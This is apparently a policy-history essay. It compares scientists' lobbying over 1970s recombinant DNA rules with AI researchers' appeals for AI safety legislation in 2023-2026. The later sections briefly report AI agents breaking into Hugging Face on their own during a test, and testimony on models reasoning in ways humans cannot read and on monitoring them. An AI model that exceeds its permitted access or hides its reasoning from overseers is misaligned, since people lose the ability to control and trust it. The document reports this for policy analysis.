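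Their complaint about laypeople was the least convincing, because a board of ordinary citizens in Cambridge had just studied the subject and let the research continue. Singer said at the March forum that the board's report "must surely quiet doubts" about whether the public could handle such questions.

### The campaign against it

The American Society for Microbiology led the opposition, and Harlyn Halvorson of Brandeis University, who had just finished a term as its president, did much of the work. By August 1977 he had gotten more than two dozen scientific societies to agree on a set of principles. Under these principles, HEW would be the regulator and could change the standards as knowledge grew. Local committees, with a substantial share of seats for researchers, would do much of the supervising. Halvorson did not oppose all legislation. He thought most of these principles were met by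 H.R. 7897, a bill from Representative Paul Rogers of Florida that Rogers's health subcommittee had approved.

Halvorson and others also met Kennedy, but by Halvorson's own account they changed little. The societies and the university lobbyists then asked for a delay, which helped because many societies had no national office and needed time to tell their members what was in the bill. The Senate left for its August recess without voting on the bill.

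Individual biologists also wrote to Congress. In June 1977 the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, an annual meeting of specialists, produced a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, with 137 signatures. The letter made good publicity because people at the same conference had first raised the alarm over recombinant DNA in 1973, so nobody could say the meeting had never taken the risks seriously.

Other arguments went well beyond the facts. Reason quoted a senior biologist who said the bill "smacks of Lysenkoism", after the Soviet campaign that suppressed genetics for ideological reasons. Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, reminded a Senate hearing of what church and state had done to intellectual freedom. Kennedy's bill would have controlled how biologists contained their experiments, but not what they concluded from them. Zinder also made the narrower point that Congress was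 setting a precedent by regulating a field of research and should not rush.

The universities' patent offices took an interest too. Kennedy's bill would have taken the regulation of recombinant DNA research away from HEW. Norman Latker, HEW's own patent lawyer, sent the text of Kennedy's speech introducing it to universities that had patent agreements with the department (Latker, *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*). In August 1977 G. Willard Fornell told Latker that HEW would treat "the proprietary aspects of our programs" better than Kennedy's commission would, and asked to be kept informed "so that we can do our lobbying bit" (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*).

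Zimmerman scorned the scientists' case, writing that most objections from outside Congress came from people who did not understand administrative law. Many of them, he wrote, had attacked the "findings" at the start of each bill as if these were Congress's opinion of biology, when their purpose was to establish its constitutional power to act. Zimmerman was trying to get a bill passed, so he was not neutral, but he was probably right that some of the anger rested on misreadings. He also pointed out that none of the 1977 bills would have replaced the NIH guidelines with different safety standards.

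### Harvard and the fight over pre-emption

While the scientific societies attacked the Senate bill, Harvard lobbied the House to pass one. Its main demand was that federal law pre-empt state and local rules. Harvard officials declined to say whether this had anything to do with the Cambridge moratorium, but a connection seems likely. Workers in one Harvard laboratory said that the moratorium had kept them from making a discovery that researchers at the University of California announced in the spring of 1977.

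In early 1978 *Playing to Win*, an article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, described Harvard's part in the effort. Administrators travelled often to Washington, the university had a registered lobbyist, and its staff had drafted their own bill. Harvard and two other universities also formed "Friends of DNA", a group that sent a newsletter on the legislation to about 75 universities. The group hired Nan Nixon to represent it in Congress, and she later registered as a lobbyist.

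The method worked at first. In Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a longer article that June, congressional staff explained how the House bill had changed. Rogers's first version contained strong pre-emption, but an amendment weakened that provision and Harvard withdrew its support. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement. Staff found errors in its procedural language, so Rogers produced another text that restored strong pre-emption, and Staggers accepted it. This version, which one congressional aide called "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", got through the committee. Aides also called Harvard's lobbying arrogant and aggressive, which Harvard denied.

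The House bill would have required a city that wanted stricter rules to apply to the Secretary of HEW. Michael Brewer, who handled Harvard's relations with government, defended this by arguing that overlapping rules wasted researchers' time and could force them to choose a university by its location. Environmental groups answered that people who lived near a laboratory should be able to decide how much risk to accept, and Kennedy agreed. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who had supported the Cambridge moratorium, said that some of his colleagues also believed in the public's right to check the research but kept quiet while the administration lobbied.

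It is unclear whether the Carter administration originally wanted federal law to override local rules. Fredrickson's committee had recommended such pre-emption in March 1977, and the National Library of Medicine says it was the main purpose of the bill his staff drafted. But a White House adviser told Chira in June 1978 that the administration's original bill had no pre-emption clause. He now thought the administration might accept one if it was moderate, because Cambridge seemed to have found a workable compromise and the White House would "hate to override the work of the community". Cambridge's moratorium had led Harvard to seek pre-emption in Washington, but the city's compromise now gave the White House a reason to limit it.

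### The evidence that changed the risk estimate

The scientific case for a strict law also weakened during 1977. Nobody had shown in 1974 that recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and his colleagues had said only that nobody could predict how bacteria with foreign genes would behave. By the autumn of 1977 biologists could give legislators several reasons to think that K-12, at least, was safe.

The most influential evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. NIH's advisory committee had already begun to revise the guidelines, and it needed to know whether K-12 carrying foreign DNA could start an epidemic. Specialists in infectious disease reviewed old and new experiments on the strain. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, survive there, harm its host and spread to others. The specialists agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not colonise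 a normal human or animal intestine. They also thought it had little or no chance of becoming infectious by picking up foreign DNA.

Other researchers had tested whether bacteria with inserted DNA would outgrow ordinary ones if they escaped. In the cases they examined, the unaltered parent bacteria outcompeted the altered ones. Further experiments addressed the fear that scientists were crossing natural barriers between species. They showed that some DNA combinations biologists had thought new could arise naturally, through reactions much like those in the laboratory. If such combinations already occurred in nature, there was less reason to expect disaster from making more of them.

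Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was an especially credible advocate of looser guidelines because he had earlier argued for caution against his own interest. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits than Berg's, and had stopped some of his own experiments. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson setting out the evidence for relaxing the guidelines, and circulated many copies of the letter.

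Much of this evidence could have influenced the rules earlier. At Asilomar two British scientists had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast for anyone to think the results through. Most of the people who made recombinant DNA had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about how infections spread. Experts on infection, whose field the alarm partly concerned, turned out to be less worried than the biologists who had raised it. Fredrickson later wrote that those who drafted the guidelines should have consulted such experts from the start.

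But the evidence covered less than the campaign suggested. The agreement at Falmouth covered only the risk of epidemics from one weakened strain, and left open what might happen with other bacteria, with viruses or in factory-sized vats. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, critics challenged some of the proposed containment levels, and NIH held further meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases before changing its draft. Susan Wright, a historian of science, has argued that officials and scientists treated the limited agreement at Falmouth as if it had settled whether the research was hazardous in general.

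The most direct test had not yet taken place. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 to find out whether the bacteria could infect mice. Opponents went to court in May 1977 to stop the experiment, and a judge did not rule against them until March 1978. In June 1978 Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". That was unfair to the work done at Falmouth, but he was right that NIH was relaxing the rules before it had the results of its own main safety experiment, which people on his side of the argument had helped to delay.

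In the second half of 1977, signers of the 1974 letter drafted a statement in which they called the rush to legislate unwarranted. They were less sure what should happen instead and wrote alternative endings. In one, they proposed extending the NIH guidelines to everyone under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the government make rules to stop communicable disease. In another, they asked for a panel of laypeople, scientists and officials to study the whole question again.

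### A breach at San Francisco

That autumn, a breach of the NIH rules weakened the argument that scientists could govern themselves. The journal *Science* reported that William Rutter's group at the University of California, San Francisco, had copied the rat gene for insulin using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers had destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. But they had waited months to tell the university's safety committee, whose report to NIH was inadequate, and NIH learned of the breach from a reporter. Copying the insulin gene was probably the discovery that the Harvard laboratory believed it had missed because of the Cambridge moratorium.

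Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois, who chaired a subcommittee on science, held a hearing on the case on 8 November 1977. He had shown no enthusiasm for heavy legislation, which made his questions harder to dismiss. Fredrickson could not explain details of the case. His office for recombinant DNA was tiny and usually kept no record of telephone calls, and one of his senior scientists had forgotten until October that Rutter had phoned him in March about a plasmid. Stevenson questioned Rutter and his colleague Herbert Boyer step by step about their actions, and told them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on the whole profession.

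A second case at the same university showed how much the guidelines depended on who funded the research. Boyer's laboratory had programmed bacteria to make somatostatin, a small human hormone, without filing the usual safety agreement with the university committee or NIH. The university explained that Genentech, a new company Boyer had helped found, had paid for the work under a contract.

Nobody was harmed in either case, and Fredrickson argued, correctly, that only administrative procedure had been breached. But the campaign against Kennedy's bill had rested on the claim that scientists would follow their own rules without inspectors. Fredrickson himself came to think that NIH needed a mild law with pre-emption within six months, or would have to give up on self-regulation. Leaders of the National Academy of Sciences nearly passed a resolution demanding a full inquiry. Fredrickson advised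 against it because he feared that Kennedy's staff would use it to call the whole voluntary system into question.

### Why no bill passed

After the Stevenson hearing, a modest law looked more likely. In December 1977 House staff, administration officials and Fredrickson worked out the two-year interim bill that Zimmerman's memorandum describes. The bill dropped the national commission and would have extended the existing safety rules to industry. A study commission with no power to regulate would have examined long-term policy. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed".

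Zimmerman correctly expected trouble over pre-emption. By June 1978 Senate aides were saying that their chamber would probably not pass a bill without some pre-emption, while Kennedy strongly supported the right of local governments to be stricter. Kennedy was also losing interest in legislation. In late May he and Stevenson had asked the Secretary of HEW, Joseph Califano, to use section 361 instead, but HEW replied that its lawyers thought this might exceed the Secretary's powers. The biologists' success also made section 361 harder to use, because it covered communicable disease and participants at the Falmouth meeting had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to spread any. Zimmerman predicted that the House and the White House would force Kennedy to act, but the full House never passed the bill, the Senate did nothing, and all the bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

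Fredrickson attributes the lack of a federal law in large part to the scientists. In his account, they made "strong appeals to the Congress", and legislators' enthusiasm for a law then cooled through 1977 and 1978. The National Library of Medicine instead attributes the outcome to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted severe penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to cities. Zimmerman attributes it to the many amendments about small points of procedure.

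These explanations apply to different bills. The biologists probably did stop S. 1217. It came out of committee in July 1977 with a powerful sponsor, when most people expected a federal law, and it lost momentum as the societies' protests and the new evidence reached senators. It is much harder to credit them with the failure of the 1978 bill. The director of NIH had endorsed that bill, Harvard had shaped its text, and the White House wanted something to pass. Harvard's lobby, the best organised in the affair, was by then asking for a law, but its insistence on pre-emption made the bill harder for Kennedy to accept and may have helped to defeat it. The biologists who wanted no law got their way partly because others could not agree on one.

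### What took the place of a law

NIH issued its revised guidelines in December 1978, effective 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments and lowered the containment levels for others, especially those with K-12. They also gave more responsibility to universities' own committees and, unlike the first version, included a procedure for changing the rules. Fredrickson admits that leaving this procedure out in 1976 was a mistake, because it froze the guidelines for two and a half years while the science advanced.

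Critics thought the timing was political. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth told Chira that NIH wanted softer standards in place before Congress could write the old ones into law. NIH denied this and said the proposals were older than the current bills. The dates support NIH on the proposals' origin, since its committee started the revision in January 1977, a month before the first such bill of that Congress. But King said he had heard the NIH director tell a meeting that he wanted the changes approved before any legislation took effect. NIH could have started the revision before the bills and still wanted to finish it before a law took effect.

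The threat of legislation also produced some concessions to the public. Califano's general counsel held a hearing in September 1978, reviewed 170 letters with NIH and met separately with environmental groups. Califano then took over appointing NIH's advisory committee and added members from outside science. Fredrickson had feared that laypeople would not follow the technical work. According to the National Library of Medicine, he changed his mind after seeing how much they reduced the political tension under the committee's chairman, Ray Thornton, a former congressman.

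Industry was the main gap that a statute would have closed. Califano asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators to apply the guidelines to companies under their existing powers. The National Library of Medicine says that the agencies "compelled" private laboratories to comply. But LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans voluntarily. His account is firsthand, and it fits the conclusion of Fredrickson's lawyers in 1977 that no existing law clearly covered everything. Still, a company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need the FDA's approval, so it had a good reason to volunteer.

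NIH could punish scientists through their grants, but it had no such power over companies that took no federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his chance of new ones for three years.

In the early 1980s, some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the NIH committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and Thornton kept the committee and kept the guidelines mandatory, but relaxed them further. Walters writes that by about 1982 little oversight remained, and universities were handling most of it.

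### The dispute over self-regulation

The safety record, which defenders of this outcome usually cite first, is weak evidence for the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen, which is reassuring about the technique. But if the experiments were harmless all along, the record would have been just as good with no rules or with Kennedy's commission. Fredrickson saw this problem and wrote that nobody should judge Asilomar by the hazards that failed to appear, since the people there could not have known they wouldn't.

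The stronger defence is that guidelines are easier to undo than laws. In 1975 nobody knew how large the risk was, and by 1979 the best evidence pointed to a much smaller risk from the most common experiments. NIH took two and a half years to adjust its own rules, even with a sympathetic director. A statutory commission with licences and inspectors might well have taken longer. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable for the sake of caution. Berg did not regret speaking out, even when the political trouble was at its worst. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes him telling a television interviewer in March 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do".

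The best-known critics are Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and wrote the history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Wright, who wrote *Molecular Politics* (1994). They object more to who decided what would be debated than to any particular containment level. They argue that scientists narrowed the debate from the uses of genetic engineering to laboratory safety, kept the public out while doing so, and left industry without binding rules.

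The record supports them on the first charge. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), says that the Asilomar organisers excluded human genetic intervention and deliberate abuse from the discussion, so that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Singer openly defended this narrow approach in 1977. She thought that scientists and the public should debate the uses of the new knowledge in broader settings, and that nobody could take responsibility for applying knowledge that did not exist yet. Her answer is reasonable for discoveries that nobody could foresee, but weaker for uses that people were already discussing. By the time a technique exists, somebody has usually invested money in it. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and companies and universities were soon patenting genes.

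The charge that scientists shut out the public is fair for Asilomar but less so for what came later. Besides scientists, the meeting included mainly a few lawyers and invited journalists, and the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until it ended. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the meeting never formally discussed it. From February 1976, however, NIH held public hearings, and it published thousands of pages of its correspondence. Laypeople joined the advisory committee after 1978. They could influence how strictly NIH applied the rules, but by then most of the larger questions were no longer open for discussion.

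Krimsky and Wright's argument about industry is well supported. Fredrickson, Singer, Zimmerman and Kennedy had all agreed in 1977 that the rules should bind companies. This was the only purpose of a law that almost nobody disputed in public, but it failed with the rest of the legislation. No known disaster followed, which may mean that the companies behaved well, or only that K-12 was as safe as the Falmouth specialists thought. The biologists and universities had careers and patents at stake in avoiding strict control, but that doesn't make their evidence about K-12 wrong.

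The same argument came up at the fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in *Science* a few weeks before the celebrations, J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University wrote that Asilomar's legacy was its approach to self-regulation more than any rule it made. He argues that people treat the meeting as a "near-mythic" model of how scientists earn public trust by governing themselves. He thinks such self-governance may win only the public's acquiescence.

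The anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", took place at the same conference centre in February 2025. Its organisers, from Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute, changed the 1975 model in some of the ways that critics had asked for. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a broader group of participants and an agenda that included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. The 1975 organisers had wanted one statement that everyone could vote on, whereas the 2025 participants drafted 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says they are meant as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public.

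Despite its wider guest list, the meeting drew criticism. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, a report for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, summed up its attitude as "Move fast, don't ask questions". The entreaties also have less force than the 1975 statement, which NIH's committee adopted as interim rules the day after that meeting ended. Scientists who ignored those rules could lose their grants.

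## What have AI researchers asked American legislatures for, and with what result?

On 25 July 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that people might lose control of advanced AI. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research behind today's systems. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook. Bengio asked for national and international regulation, much more research on safety, and work on defences against AI systems that are misused or act on their own. Russell asked for more specific legal measures: a new agency to license developers, a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a mandatory shutdown switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

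The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September. It included licensing and an independent oversight body, much as Russell had asked. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licensing to the same senators in May, so Russell may only have strengthened an idea they already had. The framework did not become law.

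Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, meanwhile moved much of the Senate's work on AI into private meetings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives had "extraordinary access" to senators. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended new funding, and bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had urged Schumer to hold public hearings, think the secrecy contributed to the failure because neither the press nor the public learned why laws were needed. They may be right, but Blumenthal and Hawley's public hearings did not lead to a law either.

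Some former employees of AI companies made a narrower request, for protection of workers who report dangers. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff, made this request to Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2024. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

### California's SB 1047

Researchers came closer to a law in California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, the groups that help develop a bill) included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks directs. The atomic scientists had relied on government lawyers to draft McMahon's bill, but a researchers' organisation helped develop SB 1047 from the start.

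The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which probably excluded every model then on sale. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and harm on a similar scale from an AI system acting with little human oversight. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

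Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without retaliation. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

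Wiener had already narrowed the bill in August, partly to satisfy Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a milder duty to take reasonable care.

On 7 August, Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics two months after the letter. They thought that the next generation of AI could pose severe risks if companies built it carelessly, and that the core of the bill was the minimum needed for effective regulation. They also stressed how little the bill did, since it created no licensing system, let companies assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly liable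 for a catastrophe. Russell had asked the Senate for licensing a year earlier, so supporting this bill was a considerable retreat for him. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

Other researchers of similar standing opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that helped to start the boom in deep learning. In Fortune that August, she argued that the bill would punish a model's original developer for what other people did with it, which no developer could fully predict. She also thought the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify, and that this would hurt university researchers most, because universities can't afford to train such models themselves. Finally, she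 objected that the bill did nothing about harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and deepfakes.

Li's strongest point was about universities. The amended bill addressed some of her other objections, since it required only reasonable care and its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer still controlled. But a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If its lawyers worried about what those people might do, the easiest course would be to stop releasing models, and no amendment could force it to keep releasing them.

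Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, objected that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. The analogy works for a model that does only what its users tell it to do, but less well for one that acts on its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face on their own during a test in July 2026, for example, there was no application to regulate.

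Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, rejected the bill's premise. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its main models openly and opposed the bill. He thought existential risk was an illusion and that regulating basic research and development would do enormous damage to the field. He has since left Meta but has not changed his mind about the danger. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him: "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

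Both chambers of the legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. His point about settings was close to Ng's, and he also announced that Li would help advise the state on what to do instead. Neither fact shows that the opposing researchers caused the veto, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, and any of them could have given Newsom reason enough to refuse it.

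### The state laws that followed

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Researchers had some part in these laws, but usually alongside others. Li helped lead the group Newsom set up after the veto, and its 2025 report recommended openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but it lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* calls SB 53 Wiener's "big comeback". Hinton and Bengio both supported New York's RAISE Act, which Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored despite what Transformer describes as fierce opposition from the technology industry.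 Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois then enacted its own law, SB 315.

These laws gave companies a reason to seek pre-emption by Congress, much as Harvard had done after the Cambridge moratorium. Companies had already tried once. In 2025 a budget bill contained a clause that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Researchers can claim only a small share of the credit, because governors, state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners had also objected and had far more influence with Republican senators.

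President Trump then tried to do the same without a statute. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC answered that neither the President nor the commission has the power to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. No court had ruled yet, so the threat of pre-emption may have been enough to weaken the law.

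### The FRONTIER Act and the employees' letter

The main House bill on frontier AI began as an attempt to set federal rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in early June 2026. It would have overridden those laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

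They introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management plans, independent audits, reports of serious incidents, and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. In return, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action.

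Five days later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". About ten times as many people signed it at launch as had signed the employees' letter for SB 1047 two years earlier. The 2024 letter asked the governor to sign a bill, which he could have done immediately, but the 2026 letter asked for an international effort on AI, which no American legislature can provide alone.

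The letter appeared too late to influence the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Others were also competing for senators' attention. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows Altman leaving a meeting on Capitol Hill with Senator Ted Cruz on 29 July, the day after the letter came out. But the phrase in the letter's title caught on. By the end of September Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", though not necessarily in the sense the employees meant.

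### Coxon's warning and the response in Congress

A resignation soon got more attention in Congress than the letter had. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction in Congress as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and reported that it included members who seldom take part in debates about AI.

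Coxon's warning included no legislative proposal, so members of Congress supplied their own. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members, most of them Democrats, who called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised to introduce a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. The warning also put some members off. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

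The members who controlled the schedule were not persuaded. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, and that companies should be responsible for policing safety. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the bill he did schedule was about data centres and their effect on electricity bills. It was a concession to voters worried about AI, but it did not meet Coxon's request.

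The Senate looked more promising. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their bill with the majority leader, John Thune. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That duty was very close to the central one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the bill would have let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Thune had already told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill for some time, so it did not begin with Coxon.

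By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so his Commerce Committee could not take it up until after the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Coxon's warning probably made it easier for senators to justify a bill, but it did not resolve their disagreement over what the bill should contain.

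### The September briefing and the White House accord

Researchers met privately with senators on 16 September. Sanders had invited members of both parties to an hour with Hinton, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026) noted beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Executives had been among the main guests at Schumer's forums three years earlier.

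When asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down". NDTV Profit describes the audience only as members of Congress, so it is unclear how many Republicans came or whether anyone attended who was not already worried. The makeup of the audience matters more than its size, because Sanders was already convinced and could not pass a bill without Republicans.

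A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill, which comes closer than any other to what the most alarmed researchers want. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders had announced the plan on 15 September at an assembly organised by Tegmark's institute, with the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon also on the programme. Bannon agreed that AI needed curbs but shared hardly any policy with Sanders. He wanted to curb the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and to keep Chinese nationals out of American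 laboratories.

The White House acted before Congress did. On 29 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to let internal and external auditors assess safety, and the text left room for later regulation. Researchers had been asking for outside audits at least since SB 1047, so the accord gave them part of what they wanted. But it is voluntary, so a company that shuts out its auditor breaks no law. None of the researchers who had briefed senators two weeks earlier was a party to the accord.

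### Testimony in Washington and New York

The next day, Hawley held a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described its investigators' findings on the Hugging Face breach. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, asked for independent evaluation throughout a model's development and closer monitoring of models in training and use. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. When Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

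Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made two recommendations in his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He first asked for much greater transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to use less computing power for AI research and development. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for this, and that cutting the share to, say, 10 per cent would slow the race to automate AI research and free computing power for safety work and cheaper services to customers.

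Kokotajlo's second proposal has the advantage of being checkable. He said that if companies were really slowing down, the trend of progress towards automated AI research would bend downwards. But a government can't enforce a limit on how companies use their computers unless it can see how they use them, so this proposal depends on getting the transparency he asked for first. It would also limit what the companies most want to do, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate draft went nearly so far.

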